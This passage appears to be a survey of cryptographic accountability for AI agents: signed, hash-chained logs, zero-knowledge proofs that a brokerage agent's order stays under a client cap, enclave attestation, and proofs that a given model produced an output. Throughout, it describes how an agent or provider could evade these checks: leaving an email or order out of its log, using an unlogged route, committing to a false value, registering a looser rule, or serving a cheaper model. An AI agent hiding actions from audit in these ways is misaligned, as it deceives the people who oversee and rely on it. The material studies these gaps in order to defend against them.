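Jing and Qi report an overhead below 4.14%, measured in eight-message conversations with each of three models. In different places they apply this figure to making the proof, to verifying it and to the total added time. In the most specific passage, they write that verification took 4.14% of the total. The agent makes the proof after the conversation, so the conversation doesn't slow down, but the computing time for the proof grows faster than the number of messages. The figure is therefore a poor guide to the computing time needed to audit real conversations.

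### When a valid record is incomplete

Zhao (2026), in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, gives an invented example of a log that passes every check and still misleads. A firm claims that a person approves every external email its agent sends. The agent's signed, hash-chained log lists three emails with attachments, but the firm's mail gateway, which every outgoing email must pass through, shows four from the agent's account. Every entry in the log may still be true. The agent could have sent the fourth email by a route it doesn't log, or a person could have sent it from the same account.

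Zhao proves that better signatures can't reveal an action that an agent leaves out of its log. In one version of a month, the agent sends two emails, both with approval. In another version, it also sends a third without approval and doesn't log it. The two logs are identical, including their hashes, so an auditor who sees only the log must reach the same verdict on both. A verdict that every email had approval would be wrong in the second case. Depositing the hashes with an outsider doesn't help either, because the third email was never in the hash chain.

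To confirm the firm's claim, an auditor needs a second record of every email, written by someone the agent and its team don't control. The auditor can refute the claim with a single email that the agent certainly sent, if a complete, independent list of approvals contains none for it.

Zhao did not test the method but cites a small experiment by Dai and colleagues with 28 planted omissions and fabrications. When the agent's own software kept the log, a hash chain over it flagged none of them, while a log kept outside that software flagged all 28. These results are consistent with the proof.

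Article 12 of the EU AI Act will require high-risk systems to record events automatically, from December 2027 at the earliest. Zhao notes that the article does not specify which records would settle a given claim. It also does not require hash chains or similar protection, according to *Agent Flight Recorder*.

### Refusing actions that lack a record

Gopalakrishna addresses missing records with a deny-by-default rule. The brokerage's order system would reject any order that arrived without a valid proof that it was within the client's limit, so an agent would gain nothing by leaving out the proof.

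This works only if every order has to pass that check. If the planner still has an old password for the exchange's website, it could place the order there without a proof, and the brokerage's log would still be valid and complete for the orders that went through its own system. Gopalakrishna states this condition, and in his test deployment he confirmed that the network isolated the component that makes the proofs. But that doesn't show that there is no other way to place an order. Whoever manages the firm's passwords and network has to block the other ways, and a proof about an individual order can't show that they have.

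If each agent verifies proofs for itself, a compromised agent could also leave gaps in the log by verifying a proof and acting on it without logging it. Gopalakrishna suggests that verifiers send a signed receipt for each check to a shared log.

Even a checkpoint that nobody can avoid will let bad work through, because a receipt shows only that an action took place. Basu's receipts remain valid when the tool returns wrong data, and they don't test the agent's reasoning. In Zhao's example, a record of approval doesn't show whether the person understood what they were approving. *Actions with Receipts* (2026) therefore reports separately whether a record is intact and whether the evidence in it supports the agent's claim. A program can check that the record is intact by recomputing hashes and verifying signatures. Someone has to read the evidence to decide whether it supports the claim, unless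 the claim can be checked against a fixed rule, such as a limit on a client's orders.

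## Proofs that a private value meets a rule

A signed record can show that an agent placed an order, but somebody normally has to see the amount to check it against a limit. A predicate proof, which is a zero-knowledge proof that a hidden value meets a stated rule, removes that need. Gopalakrishna built his proof gateway to pass such proofs between AI agents. He tested it on a case in which a trading agent prepares a $7.35 million order for a retail client, and a risk agent has to confirm that the order doesn't exceed the client's $10 million cap.

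The order's value is personal data under the EU's data protection law, the GDPR, which lets a firm process only the data it needs for its purpose. Gopalakrishna argues that the risk agent therefore shouldn't get the value. A 2024 EU regulation on digital identity wallets already names zero-knowledge proofs as a way to confirm a fact about a person, such as that a customer is over eighteen, without revealing the data behind it.

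### One order through the gateway

1. The firm's governance team writes the rule, "order value at most 1,000,000,000 cents", gives it a name and version number, and signs it. A registry stores the signed rule.
2. When the risk agent needs a check, the gateway looks up the rule and verifies the signature again. It then issues a nonce, a fresh random number for this request only, together with the rule's version, the order's reference and the names of both agents.
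3. The prover, a small program that sits next to the order data, reads the value, $7.35 million.
4. The prover commits to that value.
5. The prover computes a proof that the committed value meets the rule. Everything the gateway issued in step 2 goes into the hash that sets the proof's challenge, so the proof is valid only for this request.
6. The gateway checks the proof against the rule in the registry.
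7. The gateway adds an entry to its hash-chained log with the commitment, a hash of the proof, the rule's version, the two agents' names and the result. The amount doesn't appear.
8. The risk agent receives the answer "allow" and a reference to the log entry.

Neither the prover nor the gateway contains a language model, so text planted in the client's file can't affect the check. Agents also can't write the rules. If they could, a compromised agent could register a cap of 2³¹ cents, about $21 million, and truthfully prove that its order was below that.

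Neither the Model Context Protocol nor Agent2Agent has a field for a proof. Gopalakrishna therefore defined an attachment that fits in both protocols' messages and ran the same check over each protocol.

### A commitment that allows subtraction

The gateway can't use the hash-based commitment from the brokerage example, because nobody can do useful arithmetic on hashes. It uses a Pedersen commitment:

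C = vG + rH

Here v is the hidden value and r is a random number. G and H are fixed, public points on an elliptic curve, which is a set of points with a rule for adding any two to get a third. The term vG means v copies of G added together. On a well-chosen curve, nobody can feasibly compute v from vG.

A toy version uses whole numbers in place of the points and keeps only remainders after division by 9,973. In this example, G is 12, H is 345, and amounts of money are in units of $10,000, so the order is 735 and the cap is 1,000. With 482 as the random number, the prover computes 735 × 12 + 482 × 345 = 175,110 and sends the remainder, 5,569, as the commitment.

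The commitment hides the order perfectly. For every possible value, some random number would also give 5569, so even unlimited computing power wouldn't reveal which value the prover used. To change its mind later, the prover would have to find one of those other pairs. On a real curve it could do so only if it knew how many copies of G add up to H, which nobody can feasibly calculate if the designers chose the two points independently. (In the toy version, simple division gives the answer, so a cheat could easily switch values.)

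The verifier can now subtract the commitment from the cap:

cap·G − C = (cap − v)G + (−r)H

In the toy version, the verifier calculates 1,000 × 12 − 5569 = 6431. This is a commitment to 265, the amount left under the cap, with −482 as its random number. The verifier doesn't learn 735 or 265, and the prover can't supply a different commitment because the verifier calculates it.

### Why the proof covers two ranges

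The order is within the cap if cap − v isn't negative. But arithmetic on the curve wraps around like the hours on a clock, so a negative number looks the same as a huge positive one. For an order of $12.5 million, cap − v is −250,000,000 cents, which wraps to a 76-digit number on the curve that the gateway's faster software uses. The prover therefore has to show that both v and cap − v lie in a small range, from 0 to 2³² − 1 cents, or about $43 million.

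| Order value (v) | Is v in range? | cap − v | Is cap − v in range? | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $7.35 million | Yes | $2.65 million | Yes | Accept |
| $12.5 million | Yes | −$2.5 million | No | Reject |
| −$5 million | No | $15 million | Yes | Reject |

The gateway needs to check both v and cap − v, because it would accept the $12.5 million order if it checked only v, and an order for minus $5 million if it checked only cap − v.

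Gopalakrishna built two versions of the range proof. In the simpler one, the prover writes the number in binary and commits to each of its 32 digits separately. A number with 32 binary digits can't be negative or exceed 2³² − 1, so the prover only has to show that every digit is 0 or 1. The verifier multiplies the digits' commitments by 1, 2, 4 and so on, adds them up, and checks that the total equals the commitment to the whole number.

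The prover must show that each digit is 0 or 1 without revealing which. A digit's commitment equals rH if the digit is 0, and subtracting G from the commitment leaves rH if the digit is 1. The prover can therefore give a genuine Schnorr proof that it knows r for the true case, and it forges the proof for the other case by choosing the challenge and answer first. The two challenges must add up to a total set by a hash, so the prover can choose only one freely. This means one proof must be genuine, but the verifier can't tell which.

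The other version uses Bulletproofs, a method published in 2018 that proves all the digits valid at once. Doubling the number of digits adds only 64 bytes to the proof. Unlike some SNARKs, Bulletproofs need no trusted setup, a preparatory step that uses secret numbers. Anyone who kept those numbers could forge proofs.

### Speed and tests

| One 32-digit range proof | Size | Time to prove | Time to verify |
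|---|---|---|---|
| Bulletproofs | 608 bytes | 6.2 ms | 1.0 ms |
| Digit by digit | 28.3 KB | 749 ms | 766 ms |

The paper's abstract gives the Bulletproofs figures for a 32-bit threshold check, but its results table gives the same figures for a single range, and a threshold needs two. Two separate proofs would double each figure. One combined proof would be 672 bytes by the paper's size formula, and would probably take about as long as a single 64-bit proof, which took 11.5 ms to generate and 1.8 ms to verify. Either way, the check would fit within the 10 to 50 ms that Gopalakrishna allows for a tool call in a live system.

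He timed the whole process, from looking up the rule to writing the log entry, only with the digit-by-digit version, and it took 1.5 seconds. He considers that version too slow for anything but offline audits and teaching.

When several checks are due at once, one Bulletproofs proof can cover them all. A combined proof for sixteen 64-bit ranges took 928 bytes, compared with 10,752 for separate proofs, and 13.7 ms to verify instead of 28.5. Generating it took about 173 ms, so Gopalakrishna recommends preparing combined proofs in the background. Combining proofs also leaves only one log entry for the whole batch, which makes it harder to trace an order from department to department.

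These results come from a single-author preprint, and all the timings come from one run on one virtual processor. Gopalakrishna presents the timings as evidence that the method is feasible, not as a benchmark for production systems. He has released the code, so others can repeat the run. He credits an earlier proposal, the Aegis protocol, with the idea of proving that an agent complies with a policy over private data. The developers of Aegis simulated their proof times.

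The gateway also passed eleven attack experiments. It rejected a proof with one altered bit, and it rejected valid proofs reused with a new nonce or a different version of the rule. The registry refused rules with no signature or with a signature from the wrong key, and an edit to an old log entry broke the hash chain. In a live exchange between two agents, the gateway rejected a valid proof that one of them had attached to a different order.

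The tests of outright forgery are less informative. In one, the standard prover software refused to make a proof for a $12.5 million order, but a cheat would write its own software. In another, a malicious prover committed to a 2 where a binary digit belonged, and all 2,000 of its random attempts to forge the missing proof failed, but random guesses would almost always fail even if the software had a subtler flaw. Gopalakrishna calls this a sanity check and relies on the published security proofs for the underlying methods.

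A valid proof also doesn't show what happened after the check. Llambí-Morillas and Fernández-Fernández (2026), in *Toward cryptographically verifiable authorization for autonomous AI agents*, define a proof that ties together one agent, one request, its circumstances and one policy. The verifier sees hashes of the request and the circumstances, and identifies the policy by a hash of its code and version number, so nobody can change the policy unnoticed while keeping its name. They stress that the proof shows only that the request was permissible, and that proving the agent then carried out the same request is an open problem. In the trading case, someone could edit the order after the gateway had approved it. To catch this, the system that sends orders to the market would have to check that the value it sends matches the commitment.

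### Whether the committed value is the true one

A prover can misstate a value, as the specialist did with its client's total, and still give a valid range proof. For example, it could read $12.5 million in the firm's database and commit to $7.35 million. The range proof alone therefore doesn't ensure that the committed value matches the database.

Gopalakrishna offers two simple arrangements to narrow the gap. In the one he prefers, the prover runs alongside the database, which signs the commitment, and the trading agent never holds the value. In the other, the database gives the agent the value and a signature that ties it to the commitment, so the agent can see the value but can't change it unnoticed. The second arrangement is less private but doesn't require changes to the database system.

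Neither arrangement lets a remote verifier confirm which program made the commitment. An enclave could provide evidence of this through remote attestation, but sending an attestation alongside a proof isn't enough, because a cheat could pair a genuine attestation from the approved program with a proof about some other number. Gopalakrishna therefore ties the attestation to the proof and the proof to the attestation.

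1. The program in the enclave reads the order's value and commits to it.
2. It requests an attestation from the processor and includes a hash of the commitment, the rule's name and version, the nonce and the order's reference. The attestation now fits only this commitment and this request.
3. It hashes the finished attestation and feeds the result into the range proof's challenge. The proof now fits only this attestation.
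4. The gateway checks the attestation in the usual way, recalculates the hash from step 2, verifies the proof, and logs the result.

The attestation and the proof must use the same nonce. Otherwise someone could cheat by combining a fresh attestation with an old proof that hasn't expired. The governance team also signs the hash of the approved program, just as it signs the cap, so a compromised agent can't substitute a different program.

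Gopalakrishna has tested this design only with a mock attestation authority, which is software that signs attestations in place of real hardware. Anyone can derive its root key and forge its attestations. The tests show that the steps work together and that the gateway rejects mismatched pieces. He acknowledges that they do not establish security against an attacker who controls the machine.

The coupling can also be fragile. In an early version, the prover always included an attestation, but the gateway expected one only if the governance team had registered an approved program. If the team hadn't registered a program, every proof failed. Tests of the individual parts missed the error, but a run of the whole system found it. Such a fault would stop all valid orders without letting any invalid ones through.

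Real hardware would leave another gap, because an attestation identifies the program but not the data it receives. Amazon's Nitro Enclaves, for example, have no network connection, so the order data has to pass through the host computer, which could alter it. Gopalakrishna proposes an encrypted connection from the database into the enclave. The approved program would contain the key that identifies the genuine database, so the host could delay the data but not read or change it. He has specified this connection but not measured it. It would not correct a figure that was already wrong in the database.

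### What the rules leave out

The gateway can handle rules about ranges, limits and list membership, and combinations of these with "and", "or" and "not". To cover a judgement such as "the order suits the client", the firm would have to substitute a measurable rule, for instance that the investment's risk score must not exceed the client's. The proof wouldn't show that either score is sensible.

If the firm asks a language model to judge suitability, the gateway can commit to the model's input and answer, and log both. This prevents anyone from changing them later, but the judgement may still be poor. Proving that a particular model produced the answer is possible but far slower, and wouldn't improve the judgement.

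Even though a predicate proof hides the private value, the gateway and anyone watching the network can see which agent asked for which check, how often and when. A burst of checks against the order cap reveals that a client is trading. Gopalakrishna suggests sending dummy requests or grouping real ones to obscure the pattern, but hasn't tested either.

The answers can reveal the amount if the requester can choose the limit. A requester could ask whether the order is below $5 million, then below $2.5 million or $7.5 million depending on the answer, halving the range each time. Thirty such answers are enough to find the exact amount, to the cent, of any order up to $10 million. This is another reason for a governance team to fix the limits in advance.

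That gives the governance team a lot of power. Gopalakrishna assumes that nobody has compromised the team's signing key or the gateway. Someone who stole the key could raise the cap to any amount, and the gateway would accept valid proofs that orders met the new cap. He also leaves several decisions to each firm, such as who writes the rules and whether a failed check should block an order or send it to a person. Changing a rule invalidates proofs made under the old version, so the firm must also decide what to do with orders already in progress.

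### Proofs about suppliers and steel

When agents work for different companies, source integrity is harder to establish because the claimant usually keeps the records. Researchers studied this problem in supply chains before they studied it in AI agents. *OreProof* (2026), a paper on critical minerals, describes an earlier system, PrivChain, that let suppliers attach range proofs to records of a product's origin. In *Emission Impossible*, Man, Kleppmann and Madhavapeddy (2025) propose using SNARKs to report carbon emissions. An energy supplier, a data centre, a cloud company and its customer could each prove a figure based on the previous company's without disclosing their business data. According to the paper, companies now report such emissions from unverified data because hiring an outside auditor for every report would cost too much.

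Martin Kleppmann, a computer scientist at Cambridge, now wants to extend this work to AI agents. His *Announcing the Centre for Cryptographic Trust Infrastructure (CCTI)*, published on 7 October 2026, introduces a research centre that brings together the university, the non-profit SINE Foundation, the research group Ink & Switch and the start-up Light Squares. The UK's Advanced Research + Invention Agency (ARIA) is providing an initial £2.4 million. ARIA's *Funded projects* lists Kleppmann and Martin Pompéry of SINE as leads of the project, which is part of a programme of nearly £50 million on secure coordination between agents. According to its *Scaling Trust* page, ARIA also funded a project by Kleppmann on verifiable supply-chain data, which ran from December 2025 to February 2026.

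The Centre's main example in *Trust infrastructure for AI agents* is a manufacturer whose agent is looking for a new component supplier. A supplier's agent claims that its product meets the specification, its carbon footprint is low and its finances are stable. The two companies have never dealt with each other, and the records behind the claims are confidential. The Centre hypothesises that cryptographic proofs would let such agents reach agreements that humans, or agents without cryptography, would not.

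Kleppmann uses green steel to explain how a proof could use evidence from outside a company's own database. A sample of the metal may reveal the process that made it, but not whether the electricity and hydrogen came from low-carbon sources. The steelmaker could use TLSNotary to show that a list of payments came from its bank. It would link each payment to an invoice, and each invoice to data about the goods and their emissions, with further proofs from its suppliers. A zero-knowledge proof would combine these records to show that the company bought plenty of renewable electricity and green hydrogen, but no coke, the coal-based fuel that blast furnaces use. Signed readings from trusted sensors and digital certificates from inspectors could add to the evidence.

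This would make a false claim harder to keep up, because the company would need to deceive or recruit its bank and its trading partners. But only a complete list of payments could show that the company bought no coke. The steelmaker could have paid from another account, or a sister company could have bought the coke. Zhao identified the same difficulty in agents' logs. Kleppmann notes that the company would also have to prove that it wasn't reselling another producer's steel.

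The Centre says it aims for verification "without trusted intermediaries", which seems too strong for this design. The buyer would no longer need an auditor to inspect the supplier's accounts, but it would still have to trust the bank, TLSNotary's notary, the sensor makers and any inspectors who issue certificates.

The project is only starting and has no results yet. Kleppmann plans to build prototypes with language-model agents and measure how much the proofs help agents reach agreement when they don't trust one another. The team is also developing game-theoretic models to help agents decide which further evidence would be worth producing.

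## Proofs that a given model produced an output

Checking an order against a limit takes a single comparison, so proving the result takes little computation. Suppose the brokerage's specialist agent instead gives an opinion, such as whether the order suits the client, and its provider advertises that a particular large model writes these opinions. The planner receives only the text. To save money, the provider could have used a smaller model, stored the model's weights (the numbers it learned in training) at lower precision, or cut the answer short, and the reply would still read well.

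A proof of inference shows that a committed model produced a given output from a given input. *Sable* (Solberg, 2026) writes the statement as y = F(W, x, r), where W is the weights, x is the prompt, r is a random seed used in choosing words, F is the exact procedure for running the model, and y is the reply. The verifier needs the prompt, the reply and a commitment to the weights, but not the weights.

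### Turning a model into equations

The provider first commits to the model's weights, often with a Merkle tree. To build the tree, the provider splits the weights into blocks, hashes each block, and then hashes the hashes in pairs until only one is left. With a million blocks, the provider can later reveal one block and twenty neighbouring hashes, and the verifier can recompute the final hash from them. With a single hash over all the weights, the verifier would need to see every weight to check it.

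Before hashing, the prover encodes the weights with an error-correcting code. In Sable, the encoded version is twice as long as the original, and any two different sets of weights have encodings that differ in at least half of their positions. Random spot checks can therefore expose a prover that answers using other weights.

The next step is to move the model to integer arithmetic. Models normally run on floating-point numbers, which keep a fixed number of significant digits, so rounding can make a sum depend on the order of addition. With three significant digits, 1,000 + 4 + 4 gives 1,000 when added from left to right, but 1,010 when the fours are added first. On a graphics processor (GPU), the order can change with the software and the number of requests processed together. A single rounding difference can change which word the model produces, which then affects every later word.

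Sable's integer version specifies exactly how each rounding step works. The weights and the inputs to each matrix product are whole numbers from −127 to 127. The equations keep only remainders after division by a prime, here about 2.1 billion, so large values could wrap around, as in the range proofs. Solberg prevents this by proving that the intermediate values stay within limits.

### A random check of a matrix product

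Most of a language model's computation is matrix multiplication. Suppose a layer receives two tokens, each described by two numbers. The input matrix A has rows (1, 2) and (3, 4), and the weight matrix B has rows (5, 6) and (7, 8). The prover claims that their product C has rows (19, 22) and (43, 50). A verifier with all three matrices can test this claim without multiplying A by B. It picks two random numbers, say 3 and 5. In both B and C, it multiplies the first column by 3 and the second by 5, then adds the two columns together.

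1. From the rows of B it computes 3 × 5 + 5 × 6 = 45 and 3 × 7 + 5 × 8 = 61.
2. It applies A to these two numbers: 1 × 45 + 2 × 61 = 167 and 3 × 45 + 4 × 61 = 379.
3. It mixes the columns of C in the same way: 3 × 19 + 5 × 22 = 167 and 3 × 43 + 5 × 50 = 379. The results match.

If the prover had claimed 51 instead of 50, the last result would have been 384. A dishonest prover who knew the random numbers beforehand could make two errors cancel by raising 43 by 5 and lowering 50 by 3. If the verifier picks the numbers from all the remainders modulo Sable's prime, a prover who has to guess them has at most a 1 in 2.1 billion chance of getting a wrong product past the check.

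In this toy case the check takes 12 multiplications, more than the 8 for the full product. But for two square matrices of width n, the full product takes n³ multiplications and the check takes 3n². Qwen2.5-32B, an open model on which Solberg tested Sable, has a width of 5,120. At that width the full product takes 134 billion multiplications and the check takes 79 million, about 1,700 times fewer.

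The verifier of a provider's secret model doesn't have B, however. The sumcheck protocol gets round this by shrinking a long sum to a single product. To continue the example, the verifier picks two more random numbers, 2 and 1, to mix the rows. The rows of A become (5, 8), and the results 167 and 379 become 2 × 167 + 379 = 713. The prover now has one sum to defend:

5 × 45 + 8 × 61 = 713

The prover draws a straight line through each pair of factors. The line 5 + 3t equals 5 when t is 0 and 8 when t is 1, and the line 45 + 16t equals 45 and 61 at the same values of t. The prover multiplies the two lines and sends the product, 225 + 215t + 48t², to the verifier.

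1. The verifier adds the values at t = 0 and t = 1, which are 225 and 488, and gets 713 as it should.
2. It picks a random t, say 4, where the polynomial equals 1,853.
3. The prover shows that the two lines really do multiply to 1,853 there, because 17 × 109 = 1,853.

The number 109 is a weighted sum of the entries of B, so the prover can prove it against the commitment to the weights. The number 17 is a weighted sum of the layer's inputs. Those inputs came from the previous layer, so the prover has to justify 17 there.

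A cheat who claimed 51 instead of 50 would have to justify a total of 718. The cheat could send 225 + 220t + 48t², whose values at t = 0 and t = 1 add up to 718, but at t = 4 this polynomial equals 1,873, while the committed weights give 1,853. Two different quadratic polynomials agree for at most two values of t, so choosing t at random almost always exposes the cheat. Each round halves the number of products in the sum, so a sum of 5,120 products needs thirteen rounds.

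### Lookup tables for the other steps

Some steps in a model aren't sums of products. Softmax, for example, uses exponentials to turn a list of scores into shares that add up to one. Expressing exponentials as equations takes a lot of computation, so the prover and verifier instead agree on a table of permitted inputs and outputs.

For the scores 7, 6 and 4, the distances from the highest score are 0, 1 and 3. A table of e⁻ˣ in thousandths gives 1,000, 368 and 50 for these distances. Those values add up to 1,418, so the shares are about 71%, 26% and 4%. The prover has to show that each pair it used, such as (1, 368), is in the table.

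The method that Sable uses, LogUp, does this for all the pairs at once. Suppose that the table contains 3, 5 and 7 and that the prover used 3, 5 and 5. It commits to how often it used each entry: once, twice and never. The verifier then picks a random number, say 10, and both sides of an equation have to agree:

1/(10 − 3) + 1/(10 − 5) + 1/(10 − 5) = 1/(10 − 3) + 2/(10 − 5) + 0/(10 − 7)

The left side lists what the prover used, and the right side lists the table with the counts. If the prover had used a 6, the left side would contain 1/4, and counts fixed in advance could match it only by luck. For a table of pairs, the verifier picks another random number, and the prover combines each pair into a single value by multiplying the output by that number and adding the input.

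Lookups also handle rounding. To prove that 1,853 divided by 16 rounds to 116, the prover supplies the difference, 1,853 − 16 × 116 = −3, and shows that it lies in the permitted range from −8 to 7.

The equations keep only remainders, so 2.1 billion copies of a forbidden value would add up to zero and go undetected. A Sable proof covering 16,384 tokens of Qwen2.5-32B needs about 720 billion lookups, so Solberg splits them into 726 groups, each too small to contain that many copies.

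### From one layer to a whole reply

After the provider runs the model, the prover works backwards through it, starting with the claim that the chosen token had the highest score. Sumchecks and lookups reduce that claim to claims about the last layer's weights and inputs, then about the layer before, and so on back to the prompt, which the verifier can check for itself. The prover collects the claims about weights and proves them together against the commitment. The Fiat–Shamir method then turns the exchange between prover and verifier into a single file.

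A model generates one token at a time, so proving each token separately would mean reprocessing the growing text for every token. *DeepProve* (Gailly, Hishon-Rezaizadeh and colleagues, 2026) proves the finished sequence instead. Because each token depends only on those before it, a prover can run the whole reply through the model once and check every token choice.

Sable also proves whole replies, and Solberg adds two safeguards. First, a stopping rule requires the reply to end with a stop token or at an agreed maximum length. Otherwise, the opening words of a valid reply would also be valid, and a server could cut its answers short. Second, when the model picks words partly at random, the seed is a hash whose input includes a random number from the client, so the server can't choose a seed that produces a particular reply. The server could still refuse requests until a client's number led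 to a convenient reply, so Solberg suggests that clients count refusals.

### What a proof costs

Xia and colleagues give several reasons why these proofs take so much computing. AI chips are built for 8-bit and 16-bit numbers, but proofs use numbers of 31 to 256 bits. The prover has to account for every intermediate value, not just the weights and the answer, and it has to encode and hash all of this data or combine it in other computationally intensive ways. The data can also exceed the GPU's memory, so the prover has to move it in and out repeatedly.

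| System | Model | Hardware | Tokens proved per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| zkLLM (2024) | Llama 2, 13 billion parameters | One A100 GPU, 40 GB | 2.6 |
| DeepProve (2026) | GPT-2, 124 million | CPU server | 2.9 |
| DeepProve (2026) | Gemma 3, 270 million | CPU server | 1.4 |
| Sable (2026) | Qwen2.5, 32 billion | One RTX PRO 6000 GPU, 96 GB | 44 |
| FlashProve (2026) | Llama 4 Maverick, 400 billion, of which each token uses about 17 billion | One H100 GPU, 80 GB | 110 |

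These rates are only roughly comparable, because the systems differ in security level, hardware and what they prove. For zkLLM and FlashProve, nearly all the tokens come from the prompt.

In 2024, zkLLM took 803 seconds to prove one pass over 2,048 tokens. DeepProve can prove up to 1,855 tokens per minute by spreading the work over several machines, and its proofs take 1 to 3.7 seconds to verify, but the models it proves are very small by current standards.

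Sable proves 4,096 tokens of a much larger model in 92.5 seconds. Solberg, of MoonMath.ai, calculates that Sable is 40 to 64 times faster than zkLLM per parameter and token. Some of that speedup comes from a newer GPU with 3.5 times as many cores. The proof is 134.8 MiB, and verifying it takes 19 seconds on one processor core. Generating the proof takes about 50 times as long as running the integer model and costs 6.4 cents at $2.50 per GPU-hour.

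Unlike zkLLM, Sable doesn't keep the weights secret. Each proof reveals a few values from the encoded weights, and Solberg estimates that about 19,000 proofs would be enough to reconstruct all the weights. Sable is therefore suitable only for models whose weights are already public.

FlashProve, which Anthropic built with researchers from EPFL, MIT and the company StarkWare and released on 2 November 2026, hides the model's weights. Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026) reports that the prover commits to the weights once, in about 39 minutes, and can then serve roughly 16 million requests. It also reports that each 1,024-token request gets a proof of about 18.78 MB, which takes about 17 seconds to verify on 24 processor threads, or 21 seconds on one.

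Making the proofs took 72 times as much GPU time as ordinary serving with vLLM, a widely used program for running models, and 94 times as much at the heaviest load. That is still a large improvement over an earlier system, VerInf, which took 14.3 hours to prove 1,000 tokens with the same model, according to Infobae's *Anthropic creó un sistema que permite comprobar qué modelo de IA escribió* (2026). The company Attestable claims 53 to 77 tokens per second with a different model but hasn't published its code.

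### A task with a hundred requests

FlashProve reaches 110 tokens per second only when it proves 24 requests together, which averages about nine seconds per request. *Maverick* (2026), a paper on a different way of checking inference, cites a time of 58.8 seconds for a request proved on its own, with a 1,024-token prompt and one new token. The difference matters for agents because each request often depends on the answer to the previous one.

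If the brokerage's specialist made 100 requests of 1,024 tokens each, ordinary processing would take 10 to 13 seconds of GPU time, based on the 72- and 94-fold overheads.

| | Proofs made in batches afterwards | Each proof made before the next request |
|---|---|---|
| GPU time for the proofs | About 16 minutes | 98 minutes |
| Size of the proofs | 1.9 GB | 1.9 GB |
| Verification, one proof at a time on 24 threads | 28 minutes | 28 minutes |

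If the planner waited for each proof and checked it before going on, the task would take more than two hours. Checking afterwards would be far quicker. One thread is nearly as fast as 24, so the planner could give each thread its own proof and finish in about two minutes, if the threads didn't slow one another down. But the agent would already have acted on the answers by then, so the proofs could support a claim for compensation but couldn't stop a bad order.

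Sable can handle longer requests. A hundred requests of 4,096 tokens each would take one GPU about two and a half hours, cost $6.40, and produce about 14 GB of proofs.

Real agent tasks would often exceed both systems' limits because agents usually resend the whole conversation with each request. FlashProve stops at 1,024 tokens. Solberg tested Sable up to 16,384 tokens, but his prover ran out of GPU memory at 32,000. At these prices, a firm might reserve proofs for a few important answers and rely on secure hardware or statistical checks for the rest.

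### The proved model and the model in service

A provider that runs its model in floating point may be unable to prove that the model produced a reply, even when it did. Ticong's *Anthropic Wants to Prove Which AI Model Is Actually Answering You* reports a test of 192 stored replies from ordinary floating-point inference, none of which matched the integer model's top choice at every position.

In the FlashProve results that Solberg cites, the integer model's top choice differed from the 16-bit model's at 6.8% of positions in one set of texts and 9.4% in another. Even at the lower rate, if the differences were independent, the two models would produce the same 100-token reply less than once in a thousand attempts. A mismatch is therefore poor evidence that a provider swapped the model.

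By default, FlashProve checks only the token that follows the text in its window. An optional mode checks every token of a stored reply and accepts the reply if its departures from the model's top choices stay within set limits. Passing this check doesn't establish how the provider produced the text. A buyer would need to know which tokens the proof covers and how large a departure it allows.

Solberg's solution is to serve the integer model itself, so that the proof covers what the customer gets. This reduces quality somewhat. On a standard set of Wikipedia articles, the top token from the integer version of Qwen2.5-32B differed from the original's at 13.7% of positions. Its score on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test, fell from 83.2% to 81.8%, while two common 8-bit versions lost at most 0.2 points. The integer version generated text about as fast as one of those 8-bit versions when serving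 one customer, but at 79% of that version's speed when serving 32 at once.

*FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) proposes leaving the floating-point model unchanged. It is a new preprint by a single independent researcher and has not been peer reviewed. The server records intermediate values while it answers. Afterwards, the prover commits to the record, and a hash selects random pieces of the computation to check. For each piece, the prover shows that the output is within a permitted rounding error of the correct result for the recorded inputs. Because each check starts from recorded inputs, rounding errors don't build up from layer to layer.

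With the default settings, a provider could skip just under half of the computation, or replace just under half of the generated tokens, and still pass. Song argues that realistic cheating, such as using a cheaper model, would spoil far more than half. Lowering the tolerance to 10% would require 2,073 samples instead of 315 and about 6.6 times as much proving work.

Song's experiments don't yet show that this takes less computation. A proof for a model with only 0.6 billion parameters took 450 seconds of GPU time at the weaker of two security settings. The whole process took about 103 times as long as generating the reply, so Song suggests proving only 1% of replies. A test on a 30-billion-parameter model covered only part of the computation and revealed some of the weights. The preprint also lacks a complete argument that its fastest prover keeps the hidden data secret.

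Song raises a good objection to integer models. If an honest provider sometimes can't produce a proof, the failures may leak information about hidden calculations. Serving the integer model removes most of that risk, though Sable still can't produce a proof if an intermediate value leaves its permitted range. Solberg found no such cases in 3.45 million tokens of ordinary test material or in 160 adversarial sequences, but someone who knew the weights might still find one by searching.

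FlashProve hides a model's weights but not its architecture. Infobae reports that Anthropic warns the time taken to make a proof could reveal something about the weights, a risk this version doesn't address. The system also requires deterministic decoding, with no random choice of words, and a mixture-of-experts model, in which each token uses only part of the network.

Its mathematical guarantees don't fully cover the software people would use. The developers wrote one verifier in Lean, a language for proofs that a computer can check, and proved that it accepts only statements covered by their soundness theorem. That verifier is slow, and the fast one, written in C++, has no such guarantee, although the two agreed on every test proof. Help Net Security adds that the developers don't promise an exact match between their paper, the Lean version and the running code, so someone has to compare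 them by hand. The prover has no formal checks either. A faulty prover can't make a sound verifier accept a false statement, but it could reveal weights it should hide.

### What the statement leaves out

A proof of inference identifies a model only by its commitment. If the planner takes that commitment from the provider, the provider can commit to a cheap model, claim it is an expensive one, and still produce a valid proof for every reply. Solberg proposes that a public registry list the commitment and a hash of the lookup tables and other constants, because a server that supplied its own tables could change what the model computes. If the model is open, anyone can download the weights and recompute both values. If it is secret, customers have to trust whoever vouches for those values.

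Even the right number of parameters proves little about the model's quality. Song cites a 2026 paper on the "Hollow-LLM attack", which showed that a valid proof for a nominally large model doesn't guarantee that its hidden weights contribute as much useful computation as its size suggests.

The remedy is for an independent evaluator to test the model behind the commitment. The evaluator would send its own questions, require a proof with every answer, and check all the proofs against the same commitment. It would then sign a statement containing the commitment and the test scores, and the planner would accept only proofs that matched that commitment. The specialist's Agent Card could cite the signed scores instead of the provider's own description.

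Multiple-choice tests would suit FlashProve, because a single token can give the answer. MMLU has 14,042 questions, and the prompts in Solberg's tests averaged about 700 tokens. If each prompt took up a full 1,024-token window, one H100 could make all the proofs in about 36 hours. The evaluator would have to test the exact integer version that the provider committed to, since the original model's scores may not apply to it. In FlashProve's tests, for example, the committed weights came from a compressed 4-bit copy of Llama 4 Maverick that a third party published.

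The proof also takes the prompt as given, so it doesn't establish source integrity. The model's reply will have a valid proof even if the specialist put a false total in the prompt or the model followed an instruction planted in the client's file.

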